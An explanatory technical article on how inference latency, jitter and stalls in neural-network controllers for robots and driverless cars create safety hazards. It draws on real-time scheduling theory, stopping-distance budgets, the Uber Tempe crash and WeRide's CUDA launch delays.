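# Latency and stalls as safety hazards when AI controls machines in real time

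## Why a late answer is a different hazard from a wrong one

A real-time system is a computer system that must produce the right result on time. Lipari and Palopoli (2015), in *Real-Time scheduling*, give the example of a modern car's brake-by-wire system, in which the software must command the brakes within a fixed maximum delay after the driver presses the pedal. Engineers have built such systems for decades, in aircraft, engines and factory machines, mostly around small programs whose running time they could predict. Large neural networks now do the same job in driverless cars and in robots that follow written instructions, but they are slower and their running time is harder to predict. Such a network can cause an accident by answering too late or not at all, even if every output it produces is correct.

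### One control cycle

A controller repeatedly reads the sensors, computes a command and sends it to the motors. If a robot arm does this 20 times a second, each cycle lasts 50 milliseconds (ms). *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) used this rate in simulated tests of vision-language-action (VLA) models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Depending on the setting, the measured computing time was two or three cycles for a model called π0.5 and one or five for another, SmolVLA, so only one of the four combinations of model and setting fitted into a single cycle.

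Suppose the arm's camera takes an image. The computer needs 10 ms to receive and prepare it, the model needs 100 ms to process it, and the motors respond 10 ms later. The latency, the time from a sensor reading to the moment the resulting action takes effect, is 120 ms. The model's 100 ms is the inference latency. If the next two cycles take 120 ms and 190 ms, this variation is jitter. If someone reaches into the workspace, the arm must begin to stop within 150 ms to miss the hand. That limit is the deadline, the latest time at which an output is still useful for safe control. The three cycles average 143 ms, which is within the deadline, but in the third cycle the arm would respond 40 ms too late and hit the hand.

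Staleness is how old an observation is when the robot executes the action based on it. For a single command, it equals the latency. But VLA models commonly produce an action chunk, a sequence of future actions from one inference call. *VLALagBench* (2026) gives the example of a robot that executes five actions of a ten-action chunk before it switches to a newer one. At 50 ms per action, the fifth action starts 200 ms after the first, so on the arm described above it is based on an image 320 ms old. The motors still receive a new command every 50 ms, so the command rate would not reveal the staleness. Executing more of each chunk makes the motion smoother and requires fewer inference calls, but it also slows the robot's reaction to changes around it, as *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) points out.

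A late command is hazardous because the machine keeps moving before the command takes effect. Weng and Yun's *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network...*, a paper on driving networks that can change their image resolution, gives the distance moved as speed times latency. A car going 10 metres a second with a latency of 200 ms travels two metres before the command takes effect, so a steering angle that was right where the camera took the picture may no longer be right.

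### Hard, firm and soft deadlines

Deadlines are "dictated by the environment" outside the computer, according to lecture slides from TU Wien (2024), which classify them by what happens when they are missed. A deadline is soft if a late result still has some use. For example, a video player that shows 40 frames a second has 25 ms to decode each one, and a late frame makes blocks appear on the screen. A deadline is firm if a late result has no use. A robot that picks parts off a moving belt cannot use a grasp command once the part has gone by, though it can wait for the next part. A deadline is hard if missing it may be catastrophic, as with the brakes.

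"Soft" and "firm" describe how useful a late result is, while "hard" describes the consequences of missing the deadline, so the three classes do not form a single scale. A braking command that misses a hard deadline can still be well worth executing, because even late braking lowers the impact speed. The class depends on the situation as much as on the program. For example, the arm's 150 ms deadline is hard when a person's hand is in the workspace but soft when the cell is empty.

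Lipari and Palopoli doubt that hard and soft deadlines are as distinct as traditionally thought. Many control systems survive an occasional missed deadline, and allowing a few misses can even improve their performance. They argue that researchers focus on hard deadlines largely because this separates scheduling from physics. If every task must always finish in time, an engineer can check the schedule from a few numbers, such as each task's worst-case execution time (the longest it can take on given hardware), without knowing how the car or aircraft moves. Allowing misses means the engineer must account for that motion too.

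### Safety, liveness and the time limit

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides the properties to be proved about a program into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. One of its safety properties is that a program with correct input never stops without producing the correct output. The matching liveness property is that the program does stop. A program that runs forever and prints nothing satisfies the safety property. Similarly, a stalled controller satisfies any rule of the form "never issue a dangerous command", because it issues no commands.

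Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the division exact. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of program states, and a property as the set of executions it permits. Let $\sigma$ be an infinite execution, $\sigma_i$ its first $i$ states, $\alpha$ any finite beginning and $\beta$ any infinite continuation. A property $P$ is a safety property if

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

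In words, every forbidden execution has an identifiable point at which the bad thing has happened, and nothing that follows can repair it. $P$ is a liveness property if

$$\forall \alpha\;\exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P$$

so that however badly things have gone so far, some continuation still brings the good thing about. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

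Suppose a controller must follow the rule "whenever the sensors register an obstacle, the controller eventually commands the brakes". A log that shows an obstacle and then ten minutes without a brake command does not prove a breach, because the command could still come in the next second. More generally, a finite record can expose a breach of any safety property but of no liveness property, a classical result restated in *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023). The rule as written is therefore worthless for a moving car. According to *From Liveness to Promptness*, designers who write "eventually" tend to have a bounded wait in mind.

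Adding a time bound changes the rule to "whenever the sensors register an obstacle, the controller commands the brakes within 200 ms". This is a safety property, because once the log shows an obstacle followed by 200 ms without a brake command, the rule is broken and nothing that happens later can change that. The bound must be a specific number. A rule that requires only that some bound exist is still a liveness property, because any wait so far is compatible with a longer bound.

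*Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) defines safety relative to a condition such as the progress of time. Without that condition, a formal model can include an execution in which the program takes infinitely many steps while the clock approaches 200 ms but never reaches it, and no finite part of that execution proves a breach. Real clocks do reach 200 ms, but a similar problem arises in practice because a program that reads the clock only between its own steps cannot detect its own stall. Something else has to keep time, which is why systems use watchdogs, independent timers that trigger a protective response unless the monitored program resets them.

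When the rule includes a time limit, a stall violates safety in the strict sense, and a monitor can detect it at a definite moment. Hazard analysis also covers stalls. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method for finding hazards in control systems, looks for four kinds of hazardous control action, listed in Thomas (2013). Only one of them, an unsafe command, is a wrong answer in the ordinary sense. The others are a command that safety requires but that never comes, a command that comes too early or too late, and one that stops too soon or goes on too long.

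### Four forms of failure

Weng and Yun tested uniformly slow controllers in CARLA, a driving simulator, by delaying every command from four variants of one camera-driven network by a set amount. With delays of up to 100 ms, each variant finished its route in 92 to 100% of runs and had a collision in 0 to 25%. At 200 ms, each finished in no more than about 8% of runs and had a collision in 83 to 100%. Each variant made only 12 runs at each delay, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the drop is far too large to be noise. A more serious limitation is that from 100 ms upwards Weng and Yun lengthened the control period along with the delay, so at 200 ms the car received older commands and fewer of them, five a second. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes, but the networks were the same at every delay.

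A controller can also be fast nearly always but occasionally late. Lipari and Palopoli describe the effect in a common design, where the control program writes its command into a buffer and the actuator reads the buffer at fixed times. If the program is late, the buffer still holds the previous command, and the actuator applies it again. One repeat is often harmless, but with too many misses, or too many in a row, the system may become unstable and impossible to control. How many is too many depends on the machine and the control law, so it can't be determined from the software alone.

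A silent controller sends no more commands. If its program has crashed, for example, the driver of the brake-by-wire car presses the pedal to no effect. At first, silence looks the same as lateness at the actuator, because the buffer holds an old command in both cases, and only the passing of time tells the two apart. Lateness can also turn into silence. Lipari and Palopoli print a short Linux program for a periodic task that checks the clock at the end of each job and shuts itself down if the deadline has passed. They warn that this may not be the right response, and one problem is that a single late answer ends all further answers. The check also misses a job that hangs, because it runs only after the job has finished.

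A controller can also run on schedule and still make no progress. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described this in robots that move through crowds and called it the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stands still or makes needless evasive movements. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argued that uncertainty about where people will go is not the root cause. The planner predicts each pedestrian separately, and the regions where each might be soon grow to cover the whole floor. But even if it knew every person's path perfectly, people walking shoulder to shoulder would leave no gap, and the robot would have to go round them or stop. Real pedestrians make room for each other, which a planner that treats them as moving obstacles does not account for.

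Trautman tested the idea in a university dining hall, over 488 runs. A planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as his best cooperative planner, and one robot ran into a wall while trying to make way for people. The results suggest that freezing is more than a loss of efficiency, but Trautman was comparing his own method with a rival, and he counted unsafe behaviour in general rather than measuring the danger of standing still.

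### Why checking the outputs does not help

The obvious safeguard, a checker that compares each command with the observation it was computed from and rejects bad ones, catches none of these failures. A slow network's command is correct for the image it was computed from. When a program runs late, the old command still in the buffer has already passed the check. A controller that stops sending commands gives the checker nothing to examine, and a command to hold position passes collision tests. Testing a model on recorded data misses these failures too, because the test doesn't move on to the next input until the model has answered.

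A checker that compared each command with the newest sensor reading, instead of the one the command was based on, would catch only those stale commands that have become visibly wrong. It would also have to run at the moment of execution, whether or not the model has produced anything, which would make it a timing monitor as well. It would still miss the frozen robot, whose commands are fresh and individually defensible. Detecting that failure requires measuring whether the machine is making progress.

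### Why learned controllers are more exposed

Classical controllers can also be late, and a robot can freeze without a neural network. But a simple classical control law needs only a few multiplications per cycle and takes nearly the same time every cycle. Large VLA models typically need tens to hundreds of milliseconds for one inference, according to *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

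Computation on that scale often shares a chip with other work, so one late task can delay the others. Lipari and Palopoli work through a case in which three tasks on one processor need 1 unit of time in every 4, 2 in every 5 and 2 in every 6. The load is 98%, and every task meets its deadlines. Then the first task takes 2 units instead of 1 three times in a row, and all three tasks miss deadlines, even though the other two take no longer than usual. If the first task is a neural network and another watches for obstacles, the network's overrun makes the obstacle detector late. Reserving a fixed budget of processor time for each task confines the delay to the task that overran.

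The computing time also varies with the input. A model that generates its output piece by piece takes longer the more it generates. A driving system that tracks every pedestrian has more to compute at a crowded crossing than on an empty road, so it is slower where a delay is more dangerous. Modern processors add further variation through caches and the reordering of instructions. Lipari and Palopoli note that a task's worst case can be orders of magnitude longer than its average but occur very rarely, so a short test may never trigger it. A model too large for the onboard computer runs on a server, so every answer has to cross a network, and a dropped connection stops the machine from receiving commands even if the model is working correctly.

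A smaller network or coarser input gives faster but less accurate answers. When Weng and Yun cut the image to three quarters of its width and height at a fixed control period, their simulated car kept to its lane about as well as before but ran noticeably more red lights, because traffic lights are small in the picture. They then let the car switch to full resolution within five metres of a traffic light. With a delay of 50 ms on the open road and 100 ms near the lights, red-light violations fell to 15, from 42 with the coarse image throughout, and there were no collisions. The switch relied on an oracle that knew where the lights were, but Weng and Yun suggest a map could replace it.

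## Setting the time budget from the physical hazard

Whether 100 ms is fast enough for a car depends on how far ahead it can detect an obstacle, how fast it is going and how hard it can brake. Engineers have to calculate the deadline from these factors. If they base it on the software's usual running time instead, the car may crash even when the software meets the deadline.

### An obstacle at 30 metres

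Take a car going 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) whose brakes slow it by 6 m/s². Once the brakes take hold, it needs $v^2/2a$ = 16.1 m to stop. If an obstacle comes into view 30 m ahead, 13.9 m remain for everything that has to happen before braking, and the car covers them in 1.0 s. Sharma, Qiu and Srivastava (2026), in *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears*, write the calculation as

$$\tau_{\text{react}} = \frac{s}{v} - \frac{v}{2a}$$

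where $s$ is the distance to the obstacle when it appears, $v$ the speed and $a$ the deceleration. The result is the time budget for the whole chain from sensor to brakes.

A car that takes exactly 1.0 s before braking stops just short of the obstacle. If it takes 1.5 s, only 9.2 m remain for braking, and it hits the obstacle at about 33 km/h. For a delay of $\delta$ beyond the budget, the impact speed is $\sqrt{2av\delta}$, unless the delay is so long that the car hits the obstacle before braking. Because of the square root, impact speed rises steeply even for small overruns, and a car that is 0.1 s late hits at about 15 km/h.

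The budget changes quickly with road surface and speed. On a wet road that allows braking at only 4 m/s², it falls to 0.4 s. On the dry road it is 2.9 s at 30 km/h and zero at 68 km/h, where no computer could stop the car in time. The formula also gives the maximum speed for a fixed delay. If the software and brakes together need 1.5 s, the car can stop within 30 m as long as it stays below 43 km/h.

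### Dividing the second

The 1.0 s has to cover every stage, including the ones that usually take no time because nothing has gone wrong. Here is one possible division, with illustrative figures:

| Stage | Time | Where the time goes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 100 ms | The obstacle may appear just after one camera frame, and the next comes 100 ms later |
| Confirming the detection | 200 ms | The software waits until two more frames show the obstacle |
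| Inference | 150 ms | The model processes the last frame and decides to brake |
| Noticing a stall | 250 ms | A monitor waits for an output that does not come |
| Handling the stall | 100 ms | A fallback controller takes over and commands the brakes |
| Actuation | 200 ms | Brake pressure builds up |

Designers add a confirmation stage because detectors raise false alarms, and a needless emergency stop is dangerous too. Extra frames or extra classifiers can increase certainty. *Scheduling Classifiers for Real-Time Hazard Perception Considering Functional Uncertainty* (Abdelzaher, Baruah and colleagues, 2023) considers a system that reports a hazard if any of several classifiers does. Each added classifier makes a missed hazard less likely, but it also adds false alarms and running time. Given a time limit and the highest acceptable probability of a miss, the paper's algorithm looks for the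 classifiers that cause the fewest false alarms. If the preferred classifiers overrun, the system switches at a precomputed moment to a set that can finish in time even at its worst-case speed.

On a normal run, the car doesn't need the 350 ms reserved for stalls, so it brakes early and stops 4.9 m short of the obstacle. A designer might prefer to use that time to run a larger and more accurate model, but then if a stall came at the wrong moment, the car would hit the obstacle at about 27 km/h.

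Reserving the time is useless if the monitor itself waits for the stalled component. *Maxwait* (2026) describes an emergency-braking program in which a timer, rather than the arrival of sensor data, triggers the braking code, so missing data can delay that code by at most a fixed time. Choosing that time is a separate problem.

### The fault-tolerant time interval

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, 2024). The time to detect the fault plus the time to reach a safe state must be less than this interval (*Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures*, 2024). If a car has a second driving system as a backup,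 the whole switch-over must also fit inside the interval, a requirement that *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) includes in its safety goals.

In the example above, the interval is shorter than the 1.0 s budget because it starts at the fault, which may come late. Suppose the model hangs just before it would have commanded the brakes. Sensing, confirmation and inference have already used 450 ms, so 550 ms remain before a collision becomes unavoidable. Detecting the stall, handling it and building up brake pressure take exactly 550 ms, which leaves no margin.

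This calculation treats the hazardous event as starting when the car can no longer stop in time. If an engineer counts from the impact instead, the same stall appears to leave 1.7 s, but a protective mechanism that used all of it would apply the brakes as the car reached the obstacle. Jones and colleagues report that engineers currently decide subjectively when the hazardous event starts. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, computed from distance, relative speed, visibility and similar factors. The event starts when the score passes a threshold, which makes the measurement repeatable, though somebody still has to choose the threshold. The standard also calls for dividing the interval among components but gives very little guidance on how to do so, according to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019).

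The interval also applies only to faults, so it does not cover a network that slows down merely because the street is crowded.

### Safe distance from a moving car

The stopping-distance formula assumes an obstacle that stands still. For traffic, Mobileye, an Intel subsidiary that makes driver-assistance systems, developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules that include minimum distances. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Safety Score*, give a general formula. For one car following another, it becomes

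$$d_{\min} = vt + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}t^2 + \frac{(v + a_{\text{acc}}t)^2}{2a_{\text{brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_f} + d_\mu$$

Here $v$ is the speed of the rear car and $t$ is its response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at its maximum, $a_{\text{acc}}$, throughout the response time and then brakes at no less than $a_{\text{brake}}$. It also assumes that the front car, initially at speed $v_f$, brakes immediately at its maximum, $a_f$. The last term is the gap that should remain when both cars have stopped.

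Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² until it responds, then brakes at 6 m/s². To stop just short of the front car, the rear car must start 13.6 m behind it if it responds in 0.5 s, and 23.9 m behind if it responds in 1.0 s. A car with a slow computer can therefore be as safe as one with a fast computer if it keeps further back.

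With a stationary obstacle and no acceleration, the formula reduces to the earlier stopping distance. Adding the acceleration of 2 m/s² cuts the budget at 30 m from 1.0 s to 0.7 s. A stalled controller can make a car speed up towards an obstacle if its last command, still in the buffer, was to accelerate.

A crash can still happen under RSS. The method relies on other drivers behaving badly only within reasonable limits, and its distances are only as accurate as the braking figures the engineer enters. If the front car can brake harder than $a_f$, the computed gap is too short.

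### Why one fixed deadline is often wrong

The time budget changes during a drive with speed, road surface and distance, and the computing time changes too. *Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) is an early study of both effects on real roads, based on more than 200 hours and 2,000 miles of driving recorded over three months by test cars from the company Pony.ai. The cars relied mainly on lidar, a laser scanner that delivered a new sweep every 100 ms. When processing a sweep took longer than that, the whole system's response time rose much more steeply, because the unfinished work delayed processing of the next one. Processing took longest when many obstacles were close to the car.

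In one incident, an SUV sped across a junction just as the test car was about to enter. The software recognised the SUV within one lidar interval, and the car braked hard. The two would have collided if processing had been slightly slower, or if the processing time had been the same but the test car had been going faster or had needed more distance to brake. The latency figures alone therefore couldn't show whether the car was safe.

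Zhao and colleagues then used a simulator to compare ways of assigning the software's modules to processors. One assignment gave the best average latency, another the best tail latency (the level that only the slowest few percent of responses exceed), and a third the best maximum. None of these three scored highest for safety. For example, a computer that responds in 100 ms on empty roads and 400 ms at crowded junctions may have a better average than one that always takes 150 ms, but it is slow where the car has least time. Simply counting timeouts has a similar weakness, because the right time limit differs between modules and situations.

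The comparison uses a safety score that Zhao and colleagues devised themselves. It measures how far the distance to another vehicle is above or below the RSS minimum, and it weights shortfalls more heavily. They report that the score agrees with the probability of collision in their simulator. They also found that a module's maximum latency was a better guide to its importance for safety than its average or tail latency, since the maximum tended to occur in heavy traffic and near-accidents. The study is therefore stronger evidence for looking at latency together with the scene than for discarding the usual statistics.

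*D3* (Gog, Kalra and colleagues, 2022) describes a driving system whose deadlines change with the scene, and illustrates the need for it with two pedestrian detectors. The quick one can detect a pedestrian from 40 m and the slow one from 72 m. At 7 m/s, the car needs 7.7 m to stop with the quick detector and 11.1 m with the slow one, so if someone steps out 10 m ahead, only the quick one lets the car stop in time. (The paper puts the pedestrian at 12 m, where by its own figures either detector would work.) At 17 m/s, the car needs 43.4 m to stop with the quick detector, which is more than that detector's 40 m range. The slow detector is then safer because, by the same figures, the car needs about 52 m to stop with it, well within its 72 m range.

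In this system, a central policy uses the car's speed and the predicted movements of other road users to set a deadline for the whole chain, then divides the time among the components. Each component can then run the most accurate version of its algorithm that fits its share of the time. If a component still misses its deadline, a handler immediately sends on a makeshift result, such as the previous planned path shifted to the car's present position. The policy also needs its own deadline, and if it misses it, the car can switch to a simple manoeuvre such as braking.

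Over 50 km of simulated driving designed to provoke crashes, the car had 78 collisions when its components ran at fixed intervals based on their worst-case execution times, 34 with the best fixed deadline, and 25 with changing deadlines. Most of the improvement came from abandoning the worst-case schedule, and changing the deadlines removed about a quarter of the remaining collisions. These results are useful for comparing designs but don't indicate how often a car would crash on real roads.

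Two of the test scenes show why no fixed deadline works in every situation. In one, a person steps out from behind a truck and the car, going 12 m/s, has to swerve. A deadline of 200 ms avoided the collision, but longer deadlines did not. A 125 ms deadline also failed, because the detector that could meet it was too inaccurate to notice the person until the car was 12 m away. In the other scene, the car approaches a traffic jam at 10 m/s with a partly hidden motorcycle at the end of the queue. With a 200 ms deadline, the car hit the motorcycle at 7.7 m/s, while deadlines of 400 and 500 ms left time for a detector that saw it early enough. Changing the deadline dynamically avoided both collisions, but the car still crashed in both scenes when it went 1 or 2 m/s faster.

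### Computing in the cloud or on board

If a larger model sees further, it may be worth running it on a distant server despite the network delay. Sharma and colleagues tested this for emergency braking. Their condition for a safe stop is

$$\tau_{\text{det}} + \tau_{\text{nw}} + \tau_{\text{inf}} < \tau_{\text{react}}$$

where $\tau_{\text{det}}$ is the time from the obstacle's appearance until the camera captures a frame in which the model recognises it, $\tau_{\text{nw}}$ the network round trip and $\tau_{\text{inf}}$ the inference latency. The condition leaves out sensor delay and actuation because they are the same wherever the model runs. That is fine for comparing two computers, but anyone who used it as a complete budget would overestimate the time available.

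In simulation, a car, a truck and a motorcycle approached a stationary obstacle at 20, 40 and 60 mph (32, 64 and 97 km/h). The small onboard computer ran a medium-sized detector in 95 ms. The server ran the largest version in 29 ms, and a typical round trip added 22 ms. Vehicles using the server detected the obstacle almost 20 m earlier and stopped further from it. At 40 and 60 mph, those using the onboard computer often stopped too close.

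The gain comes mostly from the better model. At 60 mph, responding 44 ms sooner saves 1.2 m, far less than the 20 m gained by earlier detection. A stronger onboard computer could run the larger model too, and Pony.ai's cars already carried server-grade processors in 2019. The simulations are better evidence for the cloud than Sharma and colleagues' theoretical argument, which uses a queueing model with randomly timed requests. In that model, the onboard computer's 95 ms processing time leads to an average response time of 1.9 s at ten frames a second. But a camera sends those frames at regular intervals, 100 ms apart, so a computer that finishes each one in 95 ms has no queue.

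The argument for computing on board rests on what happens when the network or server is slow. When the network delay rose to 55–65 ms, the fast-moving truck braked too late, and the rarest and longest delays made trucks unsafe even at 40 mph. Other work on the server also caused failures at 60 mph, though the onboard computer failed there too. A lost connection is worse than any of these delays because no time budget can cover it. A car that uses a server therefore still needs an onboard controller that can detect an obstacle and stop on its own. For the difficult cases, Sharma and colleagues suggest a hybrid in which the cloud gives an early warning and the onboard computer processes it further, which keeps the advantage of the larger model without making the stop depend on the network.

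### The missing second in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator on board to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

| Time before impact | Speed | Event |
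|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 71 km/h | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | 72 km/h | The classification switches between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle, and no predicted path crosses the car's |
| 1.5 s | 70 km/h | The software sees an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | 70 km/h | The software sees a bicycle fully in its path and can no longer steer around it, and a one-second wait begins |
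| 0.2 s | 65 km/h | The wait ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 63 km/h | The operator takes the steering wheel |

At the first detection the car was about 108 m from the point of impact. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s², so by the stopping-distance formula it had a time budget of about 4.0 s. It took 4.4 s to work out that the woman was in the car's path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and started predicting her path again. The confirmation stage had no time limit, so it could overrun the budget even though no component stalled and the NTSB found no reported sensor or system failure.

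The software then deliberately held back braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the wait because false alarms might otherwise cause needless extreme manoeuvres. But the wait began only when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a faster build-up of braking than the software allowed. The time budget was already used up by then, so another second could only make the collision harder to avoid unless the obstacle moved away or a new path opened up.

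The design relied on the operator to act during the wait, but the software did not alert her when it began. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the impact. The alert came 0.2 s before impact, too late for even an attentive operator to respond, since human reaction times typically range from 0.3 to 1.2 s, according to the figures Sharma and colleagues use.

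The wait affected the speed of the impact, but probably not whether the car hit her, since the car could no longer stop within the software's limits when the wait began. After the wait, the software would brake fully only if that could prevent the collision. It could not, so the software planned a gentle slowdown. Braking could also build up no faster than 5 m/s³, so reaching 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 s, and only 1.2 s remained. With a limit of 20 m/s³ and no wait, a rough calculation gives an impact at about 37 km/h instead of 63.

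The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* records that Uber later made both of these changes. It removed the wait, raised the limit to 20 m/s³ and allowed full braking to soften an unavoidable collision. The software also began to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than 4 s before the original moment of impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the wait, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h). At that speed, a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in 9 m, compared with 28 m at the speed in Tempe, so the software had much more time to confirm a hazard before braking.

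## Measuring inference time and bounding its worst case

The braking example left the model 150 ms. To know whether a car keeps to such limits, engineers have to time the model and the steps around it, and work out the longest a run could take.

### From the camera to the motors

Robots and driverless cars usually run neural networks on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does many calculations in parallel, while an ordinary processor (CPU) handles the other steps. The CPU receives the camera image, corrects and scales it, and copies it into the GPU's memory. It then launches the network by sending the GPU a series of small programs called kernels. If other models are using the GPU, the kernels wait. The CPU then copies the result back, converts it into a command and sends that to the motors. A hot chip lowers its clock speed, which slows every step. If the model runs on a server, the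 image also waits in network buffers and in the server's queue.

In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) timed these steps on a full-size electric van. With a driving model called DriveVA, the median time from camera image to finished plan was 1.50 s. Inference took 1.03 s of this, converting and handing over the image 0.12 s, and decoding, further preparation and publishing the plan 0.34 s. A new plan arrived only every 1.5 s, so the van followed each plan until the image it was based on was about 3 s old.

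LTF, a much smaller model, took 0.06 s for inference, but its plan was ready 0.77 s after the oldest of its three images was taken. The software spent 0.63 s waiting for the last image to arrive from a side camera, so a faster GPU would have saved almost no time. Huang and colleagues therefore treat inference time as a lower bound on latency, which can rule a model out but can't show that it is fast enough. DriveVA's inference time was within their 1.2 s deadline, but all its plans were late when timed from camera to plan.

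The lab computer and the van had the same type of GPU, but most models ran slower in the van, and all of them slowed down when the van's other software was running. The table gives the median inference time in milliseconds:

| Model | Lab | Van, model alone | Van, all software running | Van, display tools closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVA | 947 | 947 | 1,133 | 976 |
| DriveVLA-W0 | 485 | 509 | 980 | 598 |
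| ReCogDrive | 513 | 627 | 1,334 | 741 |
| WAM-Flow | 781 | 900 | 2,657 | 1,207 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 959 | 1,337 | 4,531 | 2,014 |

Most of the slowdown came from three display tools that showed the operators what the van was doing. The tools used CPU time that the models needed, so opening a display could roughly double a model's latency.

DriveVA and ReCogDrive both missed the 1.2 s deadline, and neither completed any of its five test trips. Latency probably doesn't explain all of these failures. ReCogDrive's 95th-percentile latency was only 4 ms over the deadline, and LTF completed all three trips in which the experimenters delayed each plan by an extra second.

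Heat and GPU sharing also affect inference time. *FALCON* (Que, Liu and Yao, 2026) counted the frames that took a computer over 10% longer than its own median. These made up 0.5% of frames on a small NVIDIA computer slowed by heat and 4.5% on a GPU shared with another workload.

### The launch delays at WeRide

In 2022 a test car from the driverless-car company WeRide switched to its backup system after a series of delays made its software about 30% slower than usual. Liu, Wagle and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomy Today*, reproduced the delays on identical hardware, but only after running the software for three hours. During the delays the CPU was stuck launching GPU kernels, which normally takes less than 30 µs but sometimes took up to 2,113 µs. The team had suspected an overloaded GPU because all the affected modules were running neural networks, but the GPU was idle during the delays.

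The launch function is part of CUDA, NVIDIA's closed-source software for programming its GPUs. The team intercepted CUDA's calls to the standard C library and found that launching a kernel and copying data to the GPU needed the same read-write lock, which allows many threads to read shared data at once but only one to write. Launches took the lock as readers, and copies as writers. CUDA had set the lock to favour readers, but a bug in that version of the C library made each writer pass the lock to the next waiting writer, so a series of copies could keep a launch waiting.

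Liu and colleagues estimate that a car with ten networks makes about 470 launches each time it processes its sensor data. At ten times a second, that is about 50 million launches in three hours, so a short test can easily miss a rare delay.

WeRide addressed the delays with CUDA Graphs, a feature that records a sequence of launches and copies once, then starts the whole sequence with a single call. For one vision network, this reduced lock operations from 1,242 to 171. The delays no longer appeared in WeRide's tests, and the company adopted the change. Contention is less frequent with CUDA Graphs but still possible. In the CUDA versions tested, a graph also couldn't contain a branch, such as running a second network only if the first finds a traffic light, so complex software still needed many separate graphs.

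Updating the C library would not have been enough either. With newer versions of everything, launches and copies still shared a lock, though a different one. Delays reached 110 ms when the team started 100 threads of each. The car's backup system was also exposed to such delays.

### What averages and percentiles leave out

A controller that runs 20 cycles a second, and whose 99th-percentile latency exactly equals its deadline, is late about once every five seconds, or 720 times an hour. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025), an industry benchmark, uses the 99.9th percentile, which would allow a late result about every 50 seconds at 20 cycles a second. Its designers found that this percentile captured most of the variation while keeping a test run to about a day instead of weeks. That is reasonable for comparing chips, but a car needs a far lower rate of late results if each one could cause a crash.

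A percentile also doesn't show how late the slowest results are. In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) ran a small image classifier 50,000 times while other programs kept the CPU busy. The median run took 0.8 ms, but the slowest took about 98 ms, even though the program that launched the classifier had a CPU core to itself. One such stall adds only 2 µs to the mean of 50,000 runs and doesn't change the 99.9th percentile.

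Engineers also cannot add up the percentiles of separate stages. If a system has five independent stages and each exceeds its limit in 1% of cycles, at least one stage exceeds its limit in almost 5% of cycles.

Longer tests reduce uncertainty about how often a controller misses its deadline, but slowly. If it runs for 100,000 cycles without a miss, which takes 83 minutes at 20 cycles a second, an engineer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 3 deadlines in 100,000. At that upper limit, it would still miss one every 28 minutes on average. The calculation also assumes that misses are independent and that conditions on the road match those in the test.

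### Three ways to bound the worst case

**Static analysis** calculates a limit without running the program. As *Scalable and Precise Estimation and Debugging of the Worst-Case Execution Time* (2018) explains, a tool works out every path the program can take, limits how often each loop can repeat, and models the processor's caches and pipelines. It then finds the slowest path by solving

$$\text{WCET} \le \max \sum_b c_b\, n_b$$

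where $c_b$ is the longest time that block $b$ of the program can take and $n_b$ is how often it runs on a given path. For example, if the set-up takes at most 10 µs and a loop of at most 100 repeats takes 2 µs each time, the limit is 210 µs. The result leaves out any time spent waiting for other programs, and it is only as good as the model of the hardware.

Many neural networks suit this method because they do the same operations for every input. It is hard to apply to GPUs, however, because manufacturers publish little about how they schedule work. Jeanmougin, Carle and Rochange (2025), in *Bounding the WCET of a GPU Thread Block with a Multi-Phase Representation*, describe static timing guarantees for GPU software as an open problem. Their method bounds the worst-case execution time of one block of threads on a simulated GPU, and assumes that there is no data cache and that memory accesses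 never delay one another. They consider the second assumption unlikely to hold in practice.

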